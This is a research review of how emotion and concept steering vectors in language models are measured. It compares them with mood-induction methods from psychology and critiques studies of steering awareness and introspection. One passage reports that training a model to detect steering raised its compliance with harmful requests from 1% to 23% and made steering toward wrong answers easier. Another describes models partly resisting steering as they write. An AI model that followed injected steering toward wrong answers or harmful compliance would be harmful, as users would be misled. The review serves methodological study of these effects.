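*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports activation changes that are open to this problem. Jeong steered nine models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, towards states such as calm, hostility and desperation. Jeong added an emotion vector at every layer, after scaling it to length one and multiplying it by the steering strength and the length of the activation. The "activation delta" was the projection onto the target emotion with steering minus the projection without it. All 45 deltas in the main results (nine models in five conditions) had the expected sign.

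The deltas would have had that sign even if the vectors had meant nothing, as long as later layers did not cancel the edits. Suppose every activation has a length of 100, the strength is 0.03, and the model has 20 layers. Each edit adds 3 to the reading, so the edits alone add 60 by the last layer. A random vector would also add 60. Jeong could have avoided this problem by running the finished text through the unsteered model and measuring there, but the paper's definition of the delta includes neither this step nor a correction for the edits.

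The sizes of the deltas, which range from +16 in a Llama model to +7,591 in a Gemma model, are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jeong attributes most of this difference to the fact that Gemma's activations nearly all point the same way, and does not read it as a difference in the strength of emotion. But the part of a delta that is guaranteed by adding the vector depends on how long the activations are, because the procedure multiplies the vector by that length. Dividing each delta by the amount added would show how much of the difference is left to explain.

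Vectors for opposite emotions can also overlap. Jeong found a cosine of 0.32 between the "happy" and "sad" vectors in one model. Adding 10 units of that sad vector would raise the happy reading at the same point by 3.2, but this increase would come from the overlap and wouldn't show that the model had become happier.

Jeong's better evidence comes from a separate emotion classifier, which found a shift in the expected direction in 37 of 40 generated texts. When GPT-2 was used to steer an aggressive text towards calm, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. Because the classifier could have found no such shift, this result supports the claim that steering changed the text's emotional tone. It is less specific about which emotion replaced the anger, since the probability of *joy* rose, to 0.527. A classifier's standard can also be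 too low. At high strengths, one of the Gemma models repeated words such as "contentment", which a classifier might well count as a success.

### Checks that do not read the vector

An experimenter who steers a model can ask it to name its state, have someone else judge its text, or give it tasks that would reveal a person's mood. Each of these checks can fail, and some have failed in published studies.

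In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) asked steered models to choose their current emotion from seven labels (six emotions and "neutral"). A model passed only if the target label was more probable than every other label. They used ten wordings of the question and shuffled the labels so that a model could not pass by favouring the first option. They steered one layer at a time, at several strengths, in Qwen2.5 models with 88 layers in total.

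| Target emotion | Layers passing at α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 20 | α = 40 | α = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 20 of 88 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 29 |
| Happiness | 3 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 19 |
| Sadness | 0 | 15 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Fear | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Disgust | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Surprise | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Fear, disgust and surprise never passed at more than 7 layers, while anger passed at 20 even with the weakest steering. Without figures for unsteered models, it is hard to know how much of the anger result came from the vector and how much from the models' tendency to choose "anger" anyway.

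Lin and colleagues then studied how emotions affect choices in games, but there they steered the middle third of the layers together, at strengths between 0.6 and 1.5. Steering many layers together is stronger than steering one, so the zeros in the first column don't show whether the induction worked in the games. If a "fear" vector changes how a model bids in an auction, these results give little reason to think fear caused the change.

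A model's self-report is inconclusive. Even if the vector induced anger, the model may answer "neutral" because its training taught it to, and it may report anger only because the vector made the word "anger" more probable.

An experimenter can have an external judge assess the replies, which avoids relying on the model's description of itself. Martorell and Bianchi steered their eight models along each of their four probes and used another language model as the judge. For each of 20 user messages, the judge received one reply written with a positive push and one with a negative push, in random order, and chose the one that better expressed the state in question, such as happiness. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judge's accuracy ranged from 63% to 97% across the 32 combinations of model and state, with a median of 82%.

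The judge compared replies steered in opposite directions, so it could have succeeded because negative steering made replies sadder while positive steering did nothing. Including an unsteered reply in the comparison would show whether positive steering had an effect. A judge asked only to choose the happier reply also won't report that the happier reply was more careless, so it would help to ask about other qualities.

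Martorell and Bianchi also checked their probes without adding any vector. They told a model to reply in the happiest way possible, or in the saddest, and then removed this instruction before measuring the reply with the probe. The probe gave higher scores to the replies written under the "high" instruction in all 32 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. This is a fair test of a probe because ordinary input produced the difference. They concede that the probes may measure the emotion a text expresses instead of a separate internal state.

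Psychologists have less direct methods. A sad person tends to remember more of the gloomy words on a list and to expect the worst in an ambiguous situation. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, adapted such tasks for a benchmark called PsySET. It includes six measures of emotion:

- choosing an emotion from a shuffled list
- describing current feelings freely
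- completing fragments of words that could become emotional or neutral ones
- recalling words from a list that mixes positive and negative ones
- making up a personal memory
- completing a description of an ambiguous situation

GPT-4o labelled the emotion in the longer texts. For single words, the benchmark measures how far the words lie from the target emotion in valence, arousal and dominance. The longer texts and the shuffled list gave very different verdicts on some ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

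| Method | Longer texts match target | Choice from list matches target | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100.0% | 4.6 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 |
| Vector at all layers, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| Vector at layers 16 and 17, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

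A team that looked only at the longer texts would choose the vector in the third row, even though it badly damaged the model's writing. Using only the list would lead the team to reject the vector in the second row almost completely, even though its texts matched the target emotion nearly three times in four. The vectors at all layers came from different source texts than those at layers 16 and 17, so the source texts, as well as the choice of layers, could explain the contrast. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that researchers need several kinds of measure.

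The memory and interpretation tasks have the advantage of never mentioning the model's feelings. They resemble the unnoticed measures that Hauser and colleagues recommend. But a vector that makes gloomy words more likely everywhere could produce the expected results on all of these tasks without inducing anything that deserves to be called sadness. The main results also give no scores for the unsteered model on the two single-word tasks, so it is hard to tell how much steering changed the scores.

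A stricter test would distinguish the intended state from a general tendency to produce gloomy words. The model could read an ambiguous story and answer "A" or "B" to choose between a gloomy and a hopeful interpretation, with the gloomy one labelled "A" in half the trials and "B" in the other half. A vector that only made gloomy words more likely would not favour either letter.

### Written gratitude and injected gratitude

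In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, Fan (2026) tested whether two inductions that produce the same score on a check also produce the same state. The study used digital twins, in which a language model receives a profile of a real person and answers questions as that person would. Fan gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 100 such personas and ran each through every condition.

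In the written version, the model first wrote about a time when the persona felt sincerely grateful for someone's kindness. For comparison, it wrote about the persona's morning routine. A second experiment compared an event the persona could not control with one it could. These tasks and the questions after them came from an earlier study with human participants.

In the injected version, the model skipped the writing. Fan built the vectors by subtracting averages in the usual way, using about 500 texts per experiment that people had written for the two tasks in the earlier study. Fan scaled the vectors to length one and added them at layers 16, 17 and 18 while the model answered the questions, using four strengths in the direction of the target state and one in the opposite direction. In a further condition, the model neither wrote nor received a vector.

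All answers were on seven-point scales. The check measured how grateful, thankful and appreciative the persona felt, or how much in control it felt. A near measure covered a closely related state, and a distant measure covered something less related. For gratitude, these were elevation (feeling moved and uplifted) and concern for people hurt by tariffs. For lack of control, they were fatigue and a desire for predictability.

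| Condition | Gratitude (check) | Elevation (near) | Concern (distant) | Sense of control (check) | Fatigue (near) | Predictability (distant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, target state | 4.85 | 3.70 | 6.51 | 3.90 | 2.64 | 5.50 |
| Writing, comparison | 3.75 | 3.12 | 6.49 | 4.53 | 2.21 | 5.38 |
| No writing, no vector | 3.85 | 3.51 | 6.07 | 4.25 | 2.65 | 5.29 |
| Vector, strength 1.8 | 3.97 | 3.73 | 6.33 | 3.14 | 3.59 | 5.28 |
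| Vector, strength 2.5 | 4.55 | 4.48 | 6.25 | 2.92 | 3.73 | 5.22 |
| Vector, strength 3.2 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 6.61 | 2.86 | 4.06 | 5.20 |
| Vector, strength 3.9 | 6.19 | 6.01 | 6.56 | 2.39 | 4.49 | 4.75 |
| Opposite direction, strength −2.5 | 3.75 | 3.62 | 5.89 | 4.79 | 2.55 | 4.73 |

The written induction worked much as it had in the earlier study. It raised gratitude by 1.10 points, compared with 0.81 in people and 1.33 in that study's digital twins, which ran on a larger model. It affected the near measures but did not reliably affect the distant ones.

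Injection also changed scores on the checks, with larger changes at higher strengths. For gratitude, the score matched the one from writing at a strength of about 2.7 (95% interval 2.5 to 2.8). Stronger injections pushed it higher, up to 6.19. For lack of control, even the weakest injection lowered the sense of control more than writing did, so Fan found no matching strength in the range tested. At the highest strength, about a quarter of the runs in both experiments gave no usable answers, so the averages at that strength cover only the remaining runs.

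At the strength where injection and writing produced equal gratitude, injection still produced more elevation. Interpolating between Fan's averages gives an elevation of about 4.75 after injection, compared with 3.70 after writing. At a strength of 2.5, injection raised gratitude by 0.70 and elevation by 0.97 compared with the condition without writing or a vector. Writing about gratitude raised gratitude by 1.10 but elevation by only 0.58 compared with writing about a morning routine. If both methods worked only by increasing the gratitude that the check measures, the method that raised gratitude less should not have raised elevation more.

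The order of the questions in the check may partly explain the high elevation scores at strengths of 3.2 and 3.9. The model answered the gratitude questions first and the elevation questions later in the same response, so its earlier ratings were in context and may have pushed the later ones to match. This can't explain the result at 2.5, where the model gave lower gratitude ratings than after writing.

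The two directions of a vector also had unequal effects. At a strength of 2.5, the lack-of-control vector lowered the sense of control by 1.30 points relative to no vector, while reversing it at the same strength raised the sense of control by only 0.53. The reversed vector also lowered the desire for predictability by 0.55, about as much as it changed the sense of control, which was the check for this vector. The writing tasks had no reliable effect on the desire for predictability. For gratitude, the reversed vector had no reliable effect. If a vector moved the model along a single scale from one state to its opposite, equal pushes in both directions should have had roughly equal effects.

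The condition without writing or a vector is the most useful part of the design. Leaving out the writing raised elevation to 3.51, compared with 3.12 after writing about a morning routine. In the other experiment, it raised fatigue from 2.21 to 2.65, the same level as after writing about a loss of control. Someone who compared injection only with the written comparison task would have attributed these changes to the vector. The cause is uncertain because the shorter version also had a different prompt and fewer questions. Some of the fatigue questions were about "recalling and describing the event", which the model had not done.

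Matching the inductions on the check did not make them equivalent. To match them, an experimenter adjusts the steering strength until the check score reaches a target. If the score rises steadily with strength and passes the target, some strength has to match, whatever else the vector does. Fan also chose the range of strengths after trying the check on three of the personas, which made a match more likely.

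Different states can produce the same check score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a gratitude rating equals gratitude plus half of general cheerfulness, while an elevation rating equals 0.3 times gratitude plus general cheerfulness. Writing raises gratitude by 1 and cheerfulness by 0.2, while injection raises them by 0.6 and 1. The gratitude rating rises by 1.1 in both cases, but the elevation rating rises by 0.5 after writing and by 1.18 after injection.

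Fan's gratitude vector probably mixes emotion with topic and wording because of how it was built. One set of texts was about other people's kindness, and the other was about brushing teeth and getting dressed. A simple classifier could tell them apart perfectly from their vocabulary alone. The averages also included the instructions, which differed between the two tasks. Fan did this deliberately because the vector was meant to replace the written induction, which also mixes topic with emotion, rather than to isolate gratitude. Fan accepts that the vectors may track topic and wording at least as much as emotion.

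A similar doubt applies to the written version. Bukowski and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, warn that a check may show that participants recalled the right kind of event without showing that the memory changed their state. Fan's check asked how the persona felt "right now", which is better than asking about the event. But a model that has just written about being grateful could also infer from its own text that a high rating is the fitting answer. Both procedures may therefore produce high gratitude ratings, and match at 2.7, without inducing gratitude.

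Fan recommends calibrating the steering strength separately for each outcome and including a condition with the same prompt but no vector. Separate calibration is useful for simulating survey answers with realistic averages, but it does not help show that the two inductions produce the same state. A vector that needs different strengths to match gratitude and elevation has already failed that test. A stricter study would choose the strength from the gratitude check in one group of personas, fix it, and then test whether the same strength also predicted elevation and concern in a new group. It would also need the neutral writing task that Fan leaves for future work, so that the injected and written versions differed as little as possible apart from the induction.

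## Is the model reporting a state, or reacting to the question and the disturbance?

Someone who reads a page of gloomy sentences and then answers questions about sadness can usually guess what the experimenter hopes to find. A high sadness rating may come from that guess rather than from a mood. Similarly, when a researcher adds a "sadness" vector and asks the model whether it is sad, the model may answer "yes" because of the question's wording or because the vector has disturbed its computation.

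Psychologists argued for decades over whether Velten's sentences change people's moods or only their answers. Several of the controls they invented also work for language models.

### Cues about what the experimenter expects

In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) argued that most participants want a study to succeed, so they try to work out its purpose and tend to act in ways that support it. He thought psychologists were wrong to treat them as "passive responders". He called the cues that reveal a study's purpose *demand characteristics*. They include campus rumours, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For instance, people who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the experimenter expects a change. A demand effect occurs when such cues change people's responses even though the intended state is absent.

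Orne had noticed how readily people comply with a researcher's requests. Acquaintances who agreed to do a favour and were then asked for five push-ups typically replied "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" to the same request.

Orne and Karl Scheibe ran a more formal test concerning sensory deprivation, to which researchers had attributed a range of psychological effects. They left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. The experimental group had a red panic button. The ten people in the control group had no button and were told they were controls. Although nobody in either group experienced sensory deprivation, the groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures.

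Much of the participants' response to the cues seemed to happen without their awareness, so Orne did not think they were simply faking. Very obvious cues could backfire, because people who notice what the experimenter wants may shift their responses the other way while trying to be honest.

Orne asked people who could not be hypnotized to pretend that they had been, to find out how much the cues could explain. The pretenders deceived even well-trained hypnotists. If pretenders behave exactly as hypnotized people do, the cues might account for the behaviour of both. But Orne cautioned that the hypnotized group may not have used the cues as fully as the pretenders did.

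### The dispute over Velten's sentences

Velten's procedure is clearly open to this criticism because it tells people which mood to feel. Polivy and Doyle (1980) asked in the title of a paper whether Velten's sentences produced "affective changes or demand characteristics", and Buchwald, Strack and Coyne (1981) took up the same question. Critics pointed out that people who only acted as if they were in the mood could produce similar results. Parrott and Hertel cite a memory experiment in which people who were only acting happy or sad recalled more material that fitted the mood.

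The reply to the critics, which follows from Orne's caution, is that people who can imitate a mood on request don't necessarily do so when nobody asks them to. Parrott and Hertel also cite evidence that cover stories generally work and that participants probably don't fake their responses in any straightforward sense.

Imitating a mood also doesn't always reproduce its effects. In *Are Real Moods Required to Reveal Mood-Congruent and Mood-Dependent Memory?*, students acted happy or sad while they recounted events from their lives. Two days later, they tried to recall those events while acting in the same mood or the other one. The results differed strikingly from those of an earlier study that induced real moods. This is useful evidence, although the two studies may have differed in more than whether the moods were real.

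*In defense of the Velten mood introduction procedure* (Finegan and Seligman, 1995) tested whether demand alone could produce Velten's effects. Finegan and Seligman gave people Velten's neutral sentences with instructions to feel either a good or a bad mood. These placebo groups did not differ from each other or from a group that read the neutral sentences in the usual way. Only the cheerful and gloomy sentences produced differences in depression, anxiety and hostility. After a second study addressed two alternative explanations, Finegan and Seligman concluded that demand alone does not produce the effects.

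The placebo groups received the same instructions but not all the same cues. Readers can tell how the experimenter expects them to feel from a sentence about having too many bad things in one's life, but not from a fact about Utah. Some people in the placebo groups may also have found it absurd to become sad over dull facts, and so felt less pressure to report sadness than people who read gloomy sentences.

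Snyder and White (1982), whose work Parrott and Hertel recommend as a model, used two control groups. One only expected an elating or depressing induction, and the other received an ineffective one. Neither group showed the bias in thinking that the real procedure produced.

Parrott and Hertel, however, cite Slyker and McNally (1991), who found that instructions to cooperate in reaching a mood, with no other induction, can have effects similar to those of music or Velten's sentences. This may not be a demand effect, because the instruction can itself induce the mood. Someone asked to feel sad might think about a dead friend and really become sad. An experimenter who sees only the rating can't tell this person from someone who just ticked a high number.

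Cooperation can also affect the outcome directly. People who are trying to stay sad may search for sad memories to do so, and an experimenter would conclude that sadness had brought those memories to mind. When Parrott and Sabini (1990) induced moods with music without asking people to cooperate, they found that people tended to recall memories that contrasted with their mood. But when Parrott (1991) told participants to stop maintaining their mood, their memories still matched it. Parrott and Hertel suggest that a mood may depend on effort at first and then persist for a time without it.

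More recently, Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, showed people happy, sad or neutral images with matching music or sound. Half actively appraised each image and half just looked. Both halves received the same emotional material, so appraisal should have made no difference if their ratings reflected only what they thought the experimenter wanted. But ratings in the happy and sad conditions differed significantly less among those who appraised the images.

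Moulds and colleagues take this as evidence that the ratings are not entirely response bias. But appraising image after image may also have made the study's purpose more obvious, and Orne's account predicts that obvious cues can lead honest people to respond against what they think the study expects. Facial-expression software found no effect of the induction. Either faces are a poor guide to mood, as Moulds and colleagues think, or the ratings changed more than the moods did.

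Demand does not fully explain the effects of mood induction. Velten's sentences had effects that expectation and instructions did not reproduce, and Westermann and colleagues found in their review that effects shrank but did not vanish when researchers controlled for demand. The share due to demand depends on the procedure and the outcome, so researchers have to test for it in each study.

### What could produce a false report in a model

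A language model's answers can mislead in a similar way even if the model has no desire to please anyone, or no desires at all. Suppose a researcher adds a vector and asks, "Do you feel sad?" The question names the state, so the model only has to agree. The vector may also make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. Or the model may detect that its activations are unusual and answer "yes" because sadness is the only unusual thing the question mentions.

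A question that doesn't single out one state, such as one that uses Lin and colleagues' list of emotion labels, at least keeps a bias towards "yes" from affecting the model's answer.

Researchers can measure the influence of the question by asking it without adding a vector, just as Orne and Scheibe gave control subjects a panic button but no sensory deprivation. They can also tell an unsteered model to answer as if someone had made it sad, much as Orne asked some subjects to pretend to be hypnotized. If its answers match those of the steered model, researchers can't conclude from the answers alone that the vector induced sadness.

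### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice that someone has edited their activations. In the test, called concept injection, a researcher steers a model towards a concept such as bread and asks whether it detects anything. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports Lindsey's finding that the Claude models noticed the edits with low reliability. Lindsey counted a trial as introspection only if the model both claimed to detect an injection and named the concept.

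Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). They told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. After the model replied "Ok", the researcher asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. They used vectors for 821 concepts, from "bread" to "sadness", at many layers and strengths, which gave more than 61,000 trials with Qwen and 26,000 with Llama.

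Without a vector, neither model ever claimed to detect anything. With one, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. They named the concept much less often, with rates of 13.9% in Qwen and 12.9% in Llama at the best layer for naming, even though the language model that scored the answers had instructions to accept any related word.

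The absence of false positives is limited evidence because it rests on 30 unsteered trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama. If the true rate were 5%, 30 trials would still produce no false positives about one time in five. False positives could therefore explain the 3.6% at Qwen's worst layer, but not the 53.9% at its best.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong guesses). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and then give a default answer. They compare this with an influential psychological theory (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) that people often explain their own behaviour by making up a plausible reason afterwards.

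Lederman and Mahowald expected a model with some access to the content to make wrong guesses related to the injected concept. But the scoring counted related guesses as correct, so the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated, which weakens this part of the argument. Their other experiments avoid this problem.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept word, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. At one of Qwen's layers, this raised the rate of correctly naming the concept from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. Without a vector, the odd word did not lead either model to claim an injection.

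In another experiment, they stopped adding the vector just before Qwen began its answer. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the correct concept significantly less often when the vector had been added at layer 50 or later. So at those layers, many correct answers depended on the vector pushing Qwen towards the word while it wrote. The difference was not significant at layers 20 to 40, so this push can't explain every correct answer.

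The timing of the guesses fits the same account. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words when the vector was added at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was added at layer 35.

In a study of emotion, the report "I detect sadness" needs separate evidence that the model detected something and that it recognised it as sadness. The model may have detected a disturbance and then written "sadness" because the vector favoured that word. In that case, a correct label would be weak evidence that the model can identify its own state.

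### Is "yes" a detection?

Before crediting the models with noticing anything, a researcher has to rule out a general tilt towards "yes". Lindsey did this with unrelated questions whose answer is clearly "no", and Lederman and Mahowald used 20 questions of this kind. They also wrote questions closer to the original, which kept the announcement that something would happen on half of the trials. These are some of Qwen's results:

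| Question asked while a vector is active | "Yes" answers | Layers and strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 53.9% | Layer 30, average over strengths |
| Do you have hands you can feel right now? | 29% | Layer 30, strength 6 |
| Is Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow's mind? | 16.3% | Layer 30, strength 6 |
| Do you have a special interest in fruits? | 22.7% | All tested |
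| Do snakes have eyelids? | 2.9% | All tested |
| Are you a human? | 0.1% | All tested |

The answers to the plain questions show little sign of a general tilt toward "yes", except on the fruit question, where the tilt may be related to "apple". But the steered model said "yes" about hands and the cow often enough to show that a "yes" in this format doesn't, by itself, mean the model is reporting anything.

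Lederman and Mahowald also showed the model a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. The steered model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it answered "yes" as often as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald accept that its answers about itself at those layers may reflect a bias towards "yes" specific to this kind of prompt.

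They still conclude that detection is real at some layers, mainly between 20 and 35 in Qwen. At those layers, "yes" was more common for the original question than for the questions about the hands, the cow or the other model. On trials where the answer was "no", they also converted the activation at each layer into probabilities for the next word. In the middle layers, steering often made "yes" at least ten times as likely relative to "no", and later layers then suppressed it. For the plain control questions, steering mostly had no such effect and often made "yes" less likely relative to "no".

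An earlier version of the paper treated the gap in "yes" answers between the questions about "you" and "another model" as evidence of direct access to internal states. Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in this reading. The question about another model came with a long transcript, and when they asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, "yes" answers in the early layers became rare too. The length of the prompt may therefore have caused the gap. When they used a short prompt about another model, "yes" became much more common, though often still significantly less common than for the original question.

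This also affects the choice of layers where the researchers believe detection is real. They picked layers with few "yes" answers about the other model, but a long prompt may simply weaken the effect at some of these layers. The hands and cow questions are better evidence because their prompts are short.

Even those comparisons are hard to interpret as percentages. Suppose the disturbance adds the same amount, 4, to the log odds of "yes" for every question, and that the model detects nothing. The starting values here are invented:

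| Question | Log odds without a vector | "Yes" without a vector | Log odds with a vector | "Yes" with a vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought? | −4 | 1.8% | 0 | 50% |
| Hands? | −5 | 0.7% | −1 | 27% |
| Cow? | −5.5 | 0.4% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Are you a human? | −12 | under 0.01% | −8 | 0.03% |

These percentages resemble the real ones, even though the questions differ only in how plausible "yes" was at the start. A researcher really could inject a thought, so "yes" may start out more plausible for that question. Thirty unsteered trials would probably not reveal the difference, because with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, 30 trials produce no false positives more than half the time.

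The measurements inside the models are evidence against a push that is the same for *every* question, because it did not appear on the plain questions. A push that acts only after the announcement about half of the trials would still fit the measurements. The best test would compare the change in log odds for the question about the injected thought with the change for the questions about the hands and the cow. A clearly larger change for the injected thought would make the case for detection much stronger.

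### Control questions and control vectors

The same reasoning applies when researchers ask a steered model about its feelings. Suppose a team adds a "bliss" vector and the model becomes more willing to say that it is feeling something, or even that it is conscious. At least three explanations predict this. The vector may tilt every answer towards "yes". It may make the model less certain of everything, which pulls confident answers towards even odds. Or it may act specifically on what the model says about its feelings. In this invented example, the numbers are log odds of "yes":

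| Question | No vector | Tilt towards "yes" (add 3) | Less certainty (halve) | Specific effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are you feeling something right now? | −6 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Is the Moon bigger than the Earth? | −10 | −7 | −5 | −10 |
| Is the Earth bigger than the Moon? | 10 | 13 | 5 | 10 |

The answer to the question about feelings moves from −6 to −3 under all three explanations, so asking it more often won't distinguish them. The team can distinguish them with the two factual questions, provided it includes questions whose correct answer is "yes" as well as questions whose correct answer is "no". With only the Moon question, a loss of certainty would look like a bias towards "yes".

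Some experimental results suggest that steering can make a model less certain of its answers. Without a vector, Qwen answered "yes" to two of Lederman and Mahowald's control questions, one about remembering earlier conversations and one about destroying diamonds in a household fire. Under steering, it answered "yes" 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. These rates are consistent with a drift towards even odds, but Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without a vector, so the model may already have been close to undecided.

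The team also needs to test whether the vector changes everything the model says about itself, which questions about the Moon cannot show. For this, it needs questions about the model that don't concern its feelings, such as whether it is a language model or whether a company made it. If those answers shift as much as the answers about feelings, the vector has probably changed the model's self-description in general. For example, a vector built from stories about blissful people might make the model write more like a person, and people ordinarily say they have feelings.

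Control vectors test whether the effect is specific to bliss. If a random vector of equal norm raises "yes" answers to the feeling questions as much as the bliss vector does, there is no reason to attribute the increase to bliss. The team should use many random vectors, because a single one may have an unusual effect. Comparing the bliss vector with the average of many emotion vectors, scaled to the same length, tests whether bliss has an effect that emotion in general does not. A vector for an attitude such as scepticism tests whether any mental state would have the same effect.

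Each control leaves some explanations open. A bliss vector could change answers about feeling more than random vectors do because the model responds more strongly to any direction that its training made meaningful. It could change them more than the scepticism vector does because sceptical text contains more denials. If bliss changes these answers more than all of the control vectors do, and doesn't change the factual and self-descriptive answers, the team can say that the vector specifically affects what the model says about its feelings. This doesn't establish that the model is reporting a state, because a blissful character in a story would give the same answers.

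### Models trained to detect steering

Researchers can also train models to notice steering. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models on examples in which they had added a concept vector, a random vector or no vector. Before training, the models rarely reported an injection. Afterwards, the best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them correctly. None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none.

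The model's detection was not a response to disturbance in general. When Rivera and Africa added random vectors of matching length to a trained Gemma model, it correctly reported that no concept had been injected 94% of the time. This was partly learned, because its training had included such vectors. But it also missed concept vectors built by unfamiliar methods unless they pointed in roughly the same direction as the concept vectors used in training. It detected between 64% and 96% of those whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% of those below 0.3.

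The trained models therefore respond to a particular family of directions, whereas Lederman and Mahowald think their untrained models detect a disturbance without identifying its content. "The model detected the vector" can describe either case, so researchers need to report which directions the model detects and which it doesn't.

In the trained Gemma model, the traces of different concepts turned towards one shared direction as they passed through the layers. Their average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 where the vector was injected to about 0.75 in the last layer. A measurement in late layers may therefore pick up a general signal that something was injected, along with whatever remains of the concept.

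Models became easier to steer after they were trained to detect steering. Rivera and Africa added vectors that pushed five models towards wrong answers to factual questions. After detection training, the share of answers that matched the intended error rose in all five, by between 4.3 and 25.4 percentage points.

This is partly because strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The training also raised the Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering. These results show that a model can report an intervention and still follow it, but not that awareness of steering makes a model suggestible.

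### When a model recovers during its answer

A few models partly undo the effect of steering as they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. When they asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and went on to explain probability fairly well, although the vector was still active.

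Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The other four models, all smaller, did this less than 1% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. They counted only restarts that the model announced, so they would have missed a silent return to the subject.

The text on the page explains much of the restarting, which can look like a model noticing an internal disturbance. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. The steered model tried only 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half. Off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction without steering, and steering seems to make corrections rarer and less successful.

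The improvement after the correction is harder to explain by the text alone. McKenzie and colleagues compared steered text that followed a real correction with steered text that continued an on-topic passage of the same length. Relative to answers with no such passage, the text improved 2.1 times as much after a real correction as after the on-topic passage. They conclude that recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the recovery and treat the rest as the main thing to explain.

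Switching off 26 internal features linked to self-correction cut the restarts by a quarter. This does not establish that the model monitors its own activations, because some of the features may have more to do with how corrections are written than with detecting an error.

Restarts are rare enough that they would hardly change the average result of most steering experiments, but the prompt can make them much more common. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. An instruction that seems to be part of the background can change how the subject responds to the treatment, a problem Orne would have recognized.

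If adding a "sadness" vector makes a model's essays only slightly gloomier, the vector may be weak, or it may be strong and the model may have partly corrected its effect. To tell the two apart, researchers can score the opening of each answer separately from the rest and record any places where the model restarts its answer. They should also keep instructions about staying on task the same in every condition, including the one with random vectors.

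## What else does a steering vector change besides its target?

Sad films that also make people hostile fit a wider pattern. In *On the induction of emotion in the laboratory*, Polivy (1981) showed, through a series of laboratory studies and one observation outside the laboratory, that standard procedures meant to produce one emotion produced several.

Emotions also seemed to cluster in daily life, so a mixture may be natural. But a mixture makes it hard to tell which emotion changed people's behaviour.

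A steering vector may also change something more general than a second emotion, such as unpleasantness or intensity. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rate the valence (pleasantness) and arousal (intensity) of 27 emotion words from −1 to +1. The model rated anger at −0.67 for valence and 0.87 for arousal, and fear at −0.70 and 0.80. A vector that only made text more unpleasant and more intense could therefore look like an anger vector or a fear vector.

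### Fat-handed interventions

Philosophers of science call an intervention *fat-handed* if it changes both the intended variable and another variable that also affects the outcome. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be fat-handed and "soft", meaning that they influence a variable without fully controlling it. He thinks researchers still lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions.

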